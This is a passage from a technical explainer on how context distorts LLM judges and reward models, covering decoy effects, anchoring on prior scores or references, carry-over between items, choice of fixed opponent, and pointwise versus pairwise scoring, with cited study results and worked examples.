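The arrows run from the menu without the decoy to the menu with it. The decoy helped the target in every comparison that used numbers and in none that used pictures. The fall in the last cell did not recur when the researchers repeated the television study with about 4,000 people. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, report a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts to produce it.

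Huber, Payne and Puto published a reply in the same year. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) cites it as arguing that the attraction effect can be reproduced when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. The paper also cites a 1999 study that found the effect when people judged job candidates from video, without any numbers. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) still described the scope of the effect as in doubt.

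The reply and the null results may be compatible. A decoy seems to work when people can see at a glance that one option beats another, which a table of numbers makes easy. Long essays that take different approaches are hard to compare this way, so if attraction affects chatbot rankings at all, it seems most likely when the responses include two versions of the same short answer, one with an obvious arithmetic slip.

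### Language models as shoppers and recruiters

Early tests on language models used the same tables of numbers. In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues had models choose frying pans, phones, cars and properties by price and quality. They presented the options in every order, with and without a decoy. The bias score was the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without.

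| Model | More expensive target | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that training models to follow instructions tends to increase human-like biases. Their evidence on decoys is mixed, since several scores are negative. The score is also hard to interpret, because a third option takes choices from the other two even when there is no context effect. A model that picks at random chooses the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17. GPT-3 almost always chose the last option listed, which gives the same score. Comparing the odds of choosing the target over its rival would have avoided this problem.

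Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the other had the reverse. The decoy had two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, so it was worse than the first candidate on both but better than the second on patient care. The prompt described the two qualifications as equally important, and the researchers averaged the results over all orders of the candidates.

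The decoy raised the target's chances in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4. A detailed warning about the effect, with an example, didn't reliably reduce it. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, favouring the candidate with the most balanced qualifications. With GPT-3.5, the decoy worked only if it had the same gender as the target, although gender was irrelevant to the job. That fits the idea that decoys work because they are easy to compare with the target.

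Later models have replaced all of these, and both experiments used stylised options that hardly resemble chatbot answers.

### The Jev test

A newer and much larger experiment found no attraction effect. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and called the model 299,463 times. The tasks were to label customer requests by intent and news stories by topic, so every item had a correct label.

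For each text, the researchers compared the correct label with the strongest wrong one, first alone and then with a third label added. They focused on texts where both labels had a real chance of being chosen. If the third label resembled the wrong one, an attraction effect would help the wrong label, whereas a similarity effect would hurt it. The log-odds moved by 0.10 towards the correct label (95% interval 0.07 to 0.12), which is consistent with a similarity effect and rules out attraction in this design.

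But similarity doesn't explain everything either. A third label that resembled the *correct* one should have lowered that label's odds, but on average it had no detectable effect. Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the odds by about 0.2 in either direction, more than the variation between repeated identical calls would explain. As the list grew to 255 options, the typical shift reached about 1. Jev apparently processes the list as a whole, which changes the odds in ways that none of the named effects covers.

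An ordinary language model may be less stable than Jev. The researchers also listed the options in a prompt to Qwen3.5-4B-Base and measured the probability it assigned to each label. Adding one option typically moved the model's log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1.

The third labels in this study were similar to the wrong label but not inferior to it, so they weren't decoys in Huber's sense. Rajput and colleagues leave such decoys, compromise options and preference tasks to future work.

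### Changing the third chatbot answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested a setting closer to preference labelling. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset with several chatbot answers to each prompt, and had two Llama 3 models rank three answers at a time. One set contained answers A, B and C, and the other contained A, B and D. Under Luce's axiom, replacing C with D shouldn't affect the odds between A and B.

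| Judge | A and B swap ranks, third answer listed last | A and B swap ranks, third answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

A and B kept their order within each comparison, so a simple preference for one slot can't explain the reversals. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the ranking changes when the judge is given the same three answers twice, so some of the reversals could be ordinary inconsistency. The reversal rates are close to the 11% of pairs that changed order when GPT-5.2 ranked the same five answers presented in a new sequence. The third answer plausibly matters more when it comes first, but a longer text before A and B could make the judge's rankings less consistent whatever it contained.

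The test also can't identify attraction or compromise, because C and D were whatever answers the dataset contained and nobody knows which of them should have helped A. The three-answer menus in the Arena study of near-copies used sibling models of ordinary quality, not deliberately worse versions. None of these experiments deliberately adds a decoy or an extreme answer to a menu of free-text responses, so they don't show whether either effect occurs there.

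A direct test would use two good answers, A and B, and a flawed copy of each, with equally obvious mistakes. Judges would rank A and B alongside one of the copies, and the test would compare how often they put A above B with each copy. Under the attraction effect, each copy should help its own original, while under the similarity effect it should hurt it. If each copy shifts the log-odds by 0.5, the two sets differ by 1, and about 65 judgments of each set would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the shift were only 0.1, as for Jev, each set would need about 1,600.

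### Splitting a ranking into pairs

These effects can enter a reward model through the way developers collect rankings. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise labels. The Bradley–Terry loss then treats each pair as if the annotator had seen only those two responses.

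Suppose A has a reward of 0 and B a reward of 0.3. D is a copy of A with an obvious mistake and has a reward of −2. With D on the screen, A looks better than it otherwise would, by 0.5 in log-odds against either rival:

| Pair | Log-odds if shown alone | Log-odds within the ranking | Share of labels for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.3 | 0.2 | 55% instead of 43% |
| A over D | 2.0 | 2.5 | 92% instead of 88% |
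| B over D | 2.3 | 2.3 | 91% |

The fitted rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and −2 for D, up to a shared constant. A ranks first because its reward includes the boost from the decoy, although judges who saw only A and B would prefer B. The cycle test can't detect the error, because the log-odds of A over B, B over D and D over A are 0.2, 2.3 and −2.5, which sum to zero.

If the decoy helped A only against B, the loop would sum to 0.5 and the test could in principle detect the effect. The fit would remove part of the error, but A would still finish ahead by about 0.12.

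Taking more pairs from the same ranking doesn't remove the decoy's effect. A ranking of nine options gives 36 pairs. A appears in eight of them, and the decoy can raise A's chances in all eight. These pairs look like eight separate pieces of evidence for A, but they all reflect the same distorted impression.

The bias that decoys introduce depends on which responses tend to have them. Suppose a chatbot writes long answers 80% of the time and short ones 20% of the time, and annotators rank four at once. On average, a long answer then appears with 2.4 other long answers, while a short answer appears with only 0.6 other short ones. Long answers would more often appear beside a weaker version of themselves, so the attraction effect would teach the reward model to prefer the chatbot's usual style. A similarity effect would do the opposite, as when three near-identical answers split the vote.

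Developers could limit the problem by showing some pairs on their own and checking whether the winner changes. They would also need to record which responses were shown together, because the usual "chosen" and "rejected" format omits this information, along with the order in which the two responses appeared.

### Scores that depend on the menu

A model can instead include the menu explicitly. DeepHalo, the neural network that Zhang and colleagues developed, extends their two-response formula by adding a term for every group of other options. With A, B and D on the menu, the utility of A is

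$$u_A = v_A + v_A(B) + v_A(D) + v_A(B,D)$$

The first three terms work as before, and the new term, $v_A(B,D)$, is what B and D jointly add to A beyond their separate effects. $v_A(D)$ is positive when D is a decoy that helps A and negative when D is a similar option that hurts A. A compromise effect appears in $v_A(B,D)$, because A is in the middle only when both extremes, B and D, are present.

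Adding D to a menu of A and B changes the log-odds of A over B by

$$\big[v_A(D) + v_A(B,D)\big] - \big[v_B(D) + v_B(A,D)\big]$$

In the worked example, this expression equals 0.5. Developers can estimate the whole expression from choices, but not its four parts. To do so, they need judgments of A and B with and without D. Subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds of 0.2 within the ranking then gives −0.3, which puts B back in first place.

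The cost is in the number of menus. For $n$ responses, a model that allows every possible context effect has

$$n\,2^{n-1} - 2^n + 1$$

free numbers, by the count that Zhang and colleagues give. That is 17 for four responses and 1,793 for nine, while the Bradley–Terry model needs three and eight. Estimating all of them requires choice shares for every menu of two or more responses, including 502 different menus for nine responses. For a simulation with 20 options and menus of 15, Zhang and colleagues generated 1.24 million choices.

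DeepHalo reduces this burden in two ways. It describes each option by its features, so choices from one menu can help predict choices from another. Its designer can also limit how many options interact. On a dataset of shopping trips around San Francisco, a version limited to single options and pairs fitted almost exactly as well as one with no limit. Attraction and compromise effects both fall within that limit.

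Modelling context improved predictions modestly in a larger dataset of London journeys. DeepHalo's prediction error (log loss) was 0.643, against 0.864 for a simple version of Luce's model. But a flexible network with no context effects reached 0.683, so most of the improvement came from better use of the features. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepHalo on travel, hotels and artificial data, not on chatbot answers. Text would be harder because almost every response is new, so the network would have to detect from the wording that one answer is an inferior version of another.

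Reinforcement learning also needs a reward for one response on its own, which a menu-dependent score doesn't directly provide. The natural candidate is $v_A$, but even unlimited choice data can't separate it from $v_A(B)$ without further assumptions. Comparing menus with and without D can remove D's influence on the odds between A and B, but not the influence that A and B have on each other.

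## LLM judges that see a score, a reference answer or an earlier verdict

Besides the responses, an LLM judge's prompt may include a score from an earlier round, a reference answer, or the judge's own verdicts on previous items. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for any of these.

Anchoring moves a judgment towards a score, answer or verdict that the judge saw beforehand, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described it in the 1970s. In their best-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They guessed 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65, as Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

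### Random prior scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight language models to grade 20 answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 had written the answers to be competent but not excellent, and they covered summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Each judge graded the same texts with three prompts. The first contained only the task, the answer and the grading criteria. The second added that the answer was a revision. The third also included an attempt number and a prior score.

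The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the answer. They kept it below the pass mark to imitate a system in which only rejected answers come back for another round. The prompt presented the score as genuine.

This table compares the third prompt with the first:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
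| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4 |

The fall in score was distinguishable from zero for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. It averaged 0.05 for code review and was about 0.3 for the other kinds of task.

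The evidence that the number itself caused the fall is weaker. The third prompt also added an attempt number, and a low prior score implies that somebody rejected the answer. If judges were moving towards the number, a prior score of 1 should lower their scores more than a prior score of 3.9. On one creative-writing task, the average score GPT-4.1 gave fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when it saw a prior score. The most likely first digit of its score changed from 5 to 4, and the value of the prior score had almost no effect on this change. But on a summarising task, the score the same model gave rose by 0.27 for each extra point of prior score, which is consistent with anchoring. All the prior scores were below 4, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise a judge's scores.

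### An old label, and attempts to remove its effect

The researchers also used production data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted 441 messages into three classes, and an earlier classifier had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages with and without the classifier's label. Of the 222 messages the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the label and 11.3% when it did.

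For the other 219 messages, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label chosen at random. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label, it switched 17 to the wrong label it was shown. GPT-4.1 never saw a correct label in either test, so these figures measure only the harm from wrong labels, not any benefit from correct ones.

Telling the judge to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, or to disregard prior scores and revision history, gave mixed results. On the summarising task, the prior score lowered GPT-4.1's grade by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with the criterion-by-criterion analysis and 0.46 with the warning to disregard it. With the warning, the grade no longer depended on which prior score the judge saw, but seeing any prior score still lowered it.

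The warning worked better on the production data. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages was 74% with or without the wrong label. But on the messages the classifier had got wrong, the old label reduced corrections from 30% to 23% despite the warning. Leaving the old score or label out of the prompt is simpler and avoids the problem entirely.

### Reference answers with a score attached

Many grading prompts include a reference answer, and some state the score it deserves. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of that score in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Five LLM judges graded 4,781 responses that people had already scored from 1 to 5. The datasets included reference answers that deserved a 5, and the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write others that deserved 1, 2, 3 or 4.

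When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, judges tended to give the response a similar score. This tendency was especially clear for DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models. With a full-mark reference, the judges' scores didn't bunch in this way, and their correlation with human scores was at or near its highest. Li and colleagues therefore recommend full-mark references.

The full-mark reference still changed between 35% and 49% of the scores the same judge gave without a reference. For GPT-4o, the share of scores that changed was about twice as large as when the researchers reversed the order of the rubric. The new scores agreed better with people's, so a large change in scores isn't by itself evidence of harm.

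The references differed in both text and score, so it isn't clear which influenced the judges. A full-mark answer, unlike a poor one, shows what a good response should contain. Attaching different scores to the same reference text would isolate the effect of the score.

A scored example can also come from a different question, to show the judge how to use the scale. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tried this on RewardBench 2, which has four responses per question, one of them correct. GPT-5.4 scored each response from 1 to 10 and succeeded if the correct response alone got the highest score. It succeeded on 71.7% of questions without an example, 72.4% with a good response as the example and 73.8% with a bad one. An example from another category of question also gave 72.4%, so the benefit probably comes from seeing the scale in use.

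These gains are small, and each figure has a margin of error of about two points. They disappeared when the researchers scored each response eight times and averaged the results, which gave 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad one. Even with averaging, adding one sentence about what to look for, such as valid mathematical reasoning, gained two points.

### When an anchor carries information

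A prior score helps if it says something about this response that the judge would otherwise miss. Suppose the judge's own impression and the prior score both equal the true quality plus independent errors, with variances $v_J$ and $v_P$. The most accurate weighted average gives the prior score a weight of

$$\frac{v_J}{v_J + v_P}$$

If the judge's own estimate and the score it sees are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each should get a weight of one half, and the average has half the error variance of either alone. A random score should get no weight, and a genuine score for an earlier draft should get little if the revision fixed the fault that caused it.

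Seeing the correct answer can help a judge considerably. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate answers known to be correct. Judges gave 73.3% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 without seeing the benchmark's answer, and 97.5% when they saw it. Across the 11 judges in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), strong reference answers raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4% and also made the judges more accurate.

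An incomplete reference can also lead judges to underrate correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that a dataset marked wrong but human annotators found factually correct. Judges that had only the dataset's references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that even strong judges often failed to grade by a deliberately wrong reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. This is a failure to follow instructions, but it could protect preference labels from a bad reference.

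Guerra and colleagues also had six judges rate identical answers with and without comments from six invented people, who supported the right answer, a wrong one or a mixture. The comments moved the ratings in opposite directions for different judges, so applying a single correction to all of them would make some worse.

Even an informative anchor causes a problem if the developer counts an earlier verdict and the judgment it influenced as independent evidence. Suppose response A has a reward Δ = 1 higher than response B, so a judge working alone chooses A 73% of the time. A second judge sees the first verdict, which adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response won. The second judge then chooses A 88% of the time if A won the first round and 50% if B did, or 78% overall. The two verdicts also agree 78% of the time, compared with 61% if both judges worked alone. The extra agreement comes from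 showing the second judge the first verdict, so it isn't additional evidence that A is better.

### What an anchor does to a learned reward

Suppose a judge without an anchor would score A at 8 and B at 6 out of 10, and that one point equals one unit of log-odds. An anchor might lower a score by a fixed amount, or pull it part of the way towards the anchor. For a pull of strength $w$ towards an anchor $a$, a score $s$ becomes

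$$(1-w)\,s + w\,a$$

A $w$ of about a quarter is realistic in at least one case. On the summarising task, GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. With $w = 0.27$, the formula predicts that the prior scores would lower the grade by 0.47 on average, and the measured fall was 0.43. The formula doesn't seem to fit the creative-writing task, where the value of the prior score hardly affected the first digit of the grade.

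With an anchor of 4, the possibilities are:

| Effect of the anchor | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 2 | 88% |
| Lowers both by 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 88% |
| Lowers only A by 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| Pulls both a quarter of the way | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Pulls only B a quarter of the way | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Pulls only A halfway | 6 | 6 | 0 | 50% |

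A fixed shift cancels if it applies to both responses. A pull towards a shared anchor shrinks the gap, and an anchor on one response can shrink, widen or erase it. If A and B have anchors $a_A$ and $a_B$ and the pull is equally strong for both, the gap becomes

$$(1-w)\,\Delta + w\,(a_A - a_B)$$

With a shared anchor, the last term is zero. Every gap then shrinks by the same proportion, so the Bradley–Terry model still fits and the ranking doesn't change. The anchors in Lail and Markham's test were shared, because the judge saw the same scored example with all four responses to a question. The main risk is rounding. When $w$ is a quarter, scores of 7 and 6 become 6.25 and 5.5, and a judge that gives whole numbers may report 6 for both.

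With separate anchors, the last term can favour either response. If A's anchor is 4 and B's is 9, scores of 8 and 6 become 7 and 6.75, which removes most of A's lead. If each response keeps the same stored score in every comparison, the last term is a number for A minus a number for B, so the fitted reward absorbs it completely and the cycle test does not detect it. Drawing new random anchors for every judgment would make the term average to zero.

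An anchor may be attached to only one of the two responses. Suppose a developer compares first drafts, which have no earlier score, with revisions shown with the rejected draft's score. Given Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average shift, a revision would have to be about 0.7 points better on the five-point scale to tie with a first draft. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to penalize whatever distinguishes revisions from first drafts, including the improvements.

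### Carry-over between items in one conversation

Developers often put many items into one prompt or conversation to save money, so the judge reads its own earlier verdicts. In an early test, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*) had language models rate how relevant passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. They placed the same moderately relevant passages after either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model scored the moderately relevant passages lower after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of a pull towards what the judge has just seen. The largest Llama 2 model did the same in short batches, but there was weak evidence of the reverse in the longest ones.

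Newer judges also show a contrast effect. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single prompt, repeated in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency.

Li and Ding describe the carry-over with a formula much like the one for position:

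$$\text{log-odds of accepting} = \theta + \beta\,y_{\text{previous}} + (\text{first-item effect}) + (\text{strictness of the batch})$$

Here θ is the quality of the proposal, and $y_{\text{previous}}$ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if not. The fit for Claude Haiku 4.5 required terms for the last three verdicts, and the most recent had a β of about −1.06. A proposal with an even chance of acceptance after three rejections would have only a 26% chance if the most recent verdict had been an acceptance instead. On 100 new batches per judge, the fitted models' 95% ranges contained 34 of 36 observed acceptance rates.

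Shuffling the items and averaging the verdicts can find the best item if that item is clearly better than the runner-up. The method is unreliable for comparing the average quality of two groups, because the logistic curve distorts averages. Suppose every item in one group has a quality of −1, so the judge accepts 27% of them. In the other group, half the items have a quality of −3 and half have a quality of 1. The average quality is the same, but the judge accepts 39% of the second group.

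More data makes this mistake more likely. In simulations where average quality was equal but the spreads differed, comparing average acceptance rates led to a false finding of a difference 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% with 150. A standard test based on the fitted formula kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

The effect of a longer conversation is harder to interpret. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. Answers shifted by about 11 percentage points when the earlier answers were mostly "no", 5 when they were mostly "yes" and 10 when they were evenly mixed. Five earlier answers had as much effect as 50. Shifts were about three times as large on the questions where a model was most uncertain as on those it always answered the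 same way.

Temkit interprets the overall result as a drift towards "no", but by the paper's formula the same figures mean a drift towards "yes". A follow-up on two small models also found that "yes" became more likely after either kind of one-sided history. The evidence that history affects judgments is therefore stronger than the evidence about the direction of the effect. Even a balanced history had a large effect, so mixing good and bad items may not remove it. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item, which removes the history altogether.

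Scores can also influence each other when a judge rates several qualities of one response at once. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that later scores shifted towards earlier ones enough to reduce accuracy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reported that judging several criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), putting several criteria in one call changed judges' overall results by at most 6.5 points on research reports, but by as much as 35 points on coding tasks. Longer prompts may be harder to judge for other reasons, so the influence of earlier scores may not fully explain these results.

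### A fixed opponent

Researchers also use "anchor" to mean a fixed opponent that every model is compared with. Comparing every pair of 22 chatbots on 750 prompts takes 173,250 judgments, while comparing each chatbot with the same opponent takes about 16,000. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as the fixed opponent.

When LLM judges compare every chatbot with a single opponent, the choice of opponent matters a lot. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, any opponent would give the right ranking with enough labels, because log-odds add along a chain. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 chatbots as the opponent and compared the rankings from five LLM judges with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Depending on the judge, the rank correlation with the human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and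 worst opponents. When the judges compared every pair instead, the correlation differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. Chatbots near the middle of the ranking made the best opponents, and the strongest and weakest made the worst.

A very strong opponent beats good and bad chatbots alike, so it is hard to tell from the results which of them is better. OpenAI's o3 beat every other chatbot on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A very weak opponent causes the same problem because it loses to both. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.045 at a reward gap of 3, so the uneven match needs more than five times as many comparisons to measure the gap equally well.

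Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two chatbots if the two get different verdicts against the same opponent. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the opponent and 61% with the best choice, o3 Mini. If one chatbot does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 and 1,010 with o3 Mini, but the benchmark has only 750.

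Lack of information may not be the whole explanation. The average opponent was informative on 54% of prompts, so 750 prompts with o3 should give about as much information as 625 with an average opponent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, rankings based on an average opponent had nearly caught up with the all-pairs ranking by about 600 prompts, but the ranking based on o3 stayed far behind. The rest could be a pairing effect, if beating o3 takes different strengths from beating an ordinary chatbot. The cycle test can't check this, because comparisons with a single opponent form no cycles.

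Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are only two or three chatbots. For a larger leaderboard that needs a fixed opponent, they suggest choosing a mid-strength one and trying it on a few prompts first. In their tests, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative opponents.

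## Scoring responses alone or judging them together

A judge can score each response alone, as the standard reward model does. Its pointwise reward head computes a reward $r(x, y)$ from the prompt $x$ and a single response $y$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into a preference.

A joint-input judge reads both responses together and outputs $p(x, y, y')$, the probability that it prefers $y$, shown first, to $y'$, shown second.

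For ten responses to one prompt, a joint-input judge can assign 90 unrelated probabilities, one for each ordered pair. A pointwise head gives each response one score, and because only the differences between scores matter, it has just nine free numbers. Those scores can reflect a preference for a confident tone, but not a preference for the first or second position, a circular preference (A over B, B over C, C over A), or most effects that depend on which responses are paired.

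Averaging over both orders removes the order effect from a joint-input judge:

$$q(y, y') = \tfrac12\big[p(x, y, y') + 1 - p(x, y', y)\big]$$

The values $q(y,y')$ and $q(y',y)$ always sum to one, so it no longer matters which response came first. This leaves 45 numbers for ten responses, far more than nine scores can reproduce. Suppose a judge compares A with B on accuracy, B with C on clarity and C with A on brevity. It prefers A to B 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when A comes second, and the same figures hold for B over C and C over A. Averaging the two orders gives 70% for each pair, so the judge still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for each pair.

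Real judges produce such circles. Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on UltraFeedback, varying the order of the responses, and found circular or otherwise inconsistent preferences in 10.8% of samples for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B. Deciding the three comparisons by coin flip would produce a circle 25% of the time, so close calls could explain some of these cases.

A developer can still turn a joint-input judge's verdicts into one number per response by averaging each response's win rate against a list of rivals, but that number changes with the list. Some joint-input judges give each response its own score, but this isn't pointwise scoring, because the same answer might get a 7 next to one rival and a 5 next to another.

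### Restyling the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether scoring answers alone or judging them together affects how easily style sways a judge. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which answer each of four open models preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. They counted a flip when the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

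The pairwise judges read each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers combined the results. For absolute scoring, the same models rated each answer alone from 1 to 7, and the researchers weighted each score by the probability the model gave it.

They also built a set of 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The judges compared responses that followed every rule but differed in style. The prompt asked only about the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie.

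| Judge | Flips, absolute | Flips, pairwise | Ties, absolute | Ties, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with about 9% for absolute verdicts. The three styles had almost the same effect, and the large models did no better than the small ones.

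The experiment has no neutral rewrite for comparison. Some of the original answers came from weak models such as LLaMA-13B, and o3-mini may have improved them in ways unrelated to tone. Judgments between closely matched answers may also flip after any change of wording. These problems make it hard to say how much of the 35% is due to style. But both designs used the same kinds of rewrite, so these problems don't easily explain the difference between 35% and 9%.

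Style could also hide real faults. When a response broke one or two formatting rules but sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while the accuracy of absolute scoring barely changed. In a leaderboard test, Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, and those chatbots climbed considerably under pairwise judging but much less under absolute scoring.

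### How much of the robustness is rounding?

A coarse scale can hide a style bonus. Suppose an assertive tone raises a judge's underlying score by 0.1 points, and the judge reports whole numbers. If the underlying scores are spread evenly between whole numbers, the reported scores differ in only 10% of pairs and tie in the other 90%. Under the same assumption, a bonus of 0.07 to 0.15 points would produce the tie rates in the table.

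Tripathi and colleagues describe a probability-weighted score, but 85% to 93% of cases were exact ties. Two such averages would rarely be identical, so the ties suggest that the researchers rounded the scores or that the judges put nearly all their probability on one number. Comparing the unrounded scores would show whether the assertive version usually scored slightly higher.

Rounding can't be the only explanation, since absolute scores still differed between responses that followed the rules and responses that broke them. Breaking a rule may lower a score by more than a point, in which case the scale preserves large differences and loses small ones, whether they come from style or from quality.

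Small differences in quality can matter a lot when a developer generates several answers and keeps the best one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparison tied on 3.9%.

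GPT-5's separate scores tied in 3,662 pairs where the reference scores favoured one answer. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Choosing by separate scores achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, compared with 61.2% for direct comparison. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raised both figures.

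Landesberg argues that coarse scores aren't the full explanation, partly because forcing the scores into 20 bins hardly changed the results. But GPT-5 already gave only about 20 distinct scores, so binning them could not have changed the results much.

A finer scale doesn't help if the judge uses only a few of its scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared 9-point and 99-point scales on RewardBench. When GPT-4o's most likely score was used, ties rose from 17% on the 9-point scale to 20% on the 99-point scale. The paper also tested the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Among pairs that tied on the 9-point scale, this average favoured the better response 72% of the time. Using it for every pair raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 88%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72% to 79%.

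Developers can therefore recover much of the lost detail without showing the judge two responses at once. The same step might also bring back small style bonuses that rounding had hidden, but neither experiment tests for that.

### Does direct comparison agree better with people?

Scoring responses alone often gives different results from judging them together, but the size of the difference depends on the judge and on how researchers read its scores. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both designs on MT-Bench and on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks more appealing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) used questions about Romanian government documents, with 100 pairs for each quality they measured.

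| Test | Judge | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (Jeong and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% |
| MT-Bench, unanimous human labels (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| MT-Bench, unanimous human labels (Wang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial LLMBar (Jeong and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| Adversarial LLMBar (Jeong and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% |
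| Relevance of Romanian answers (Creanga and Dinu) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 90% |
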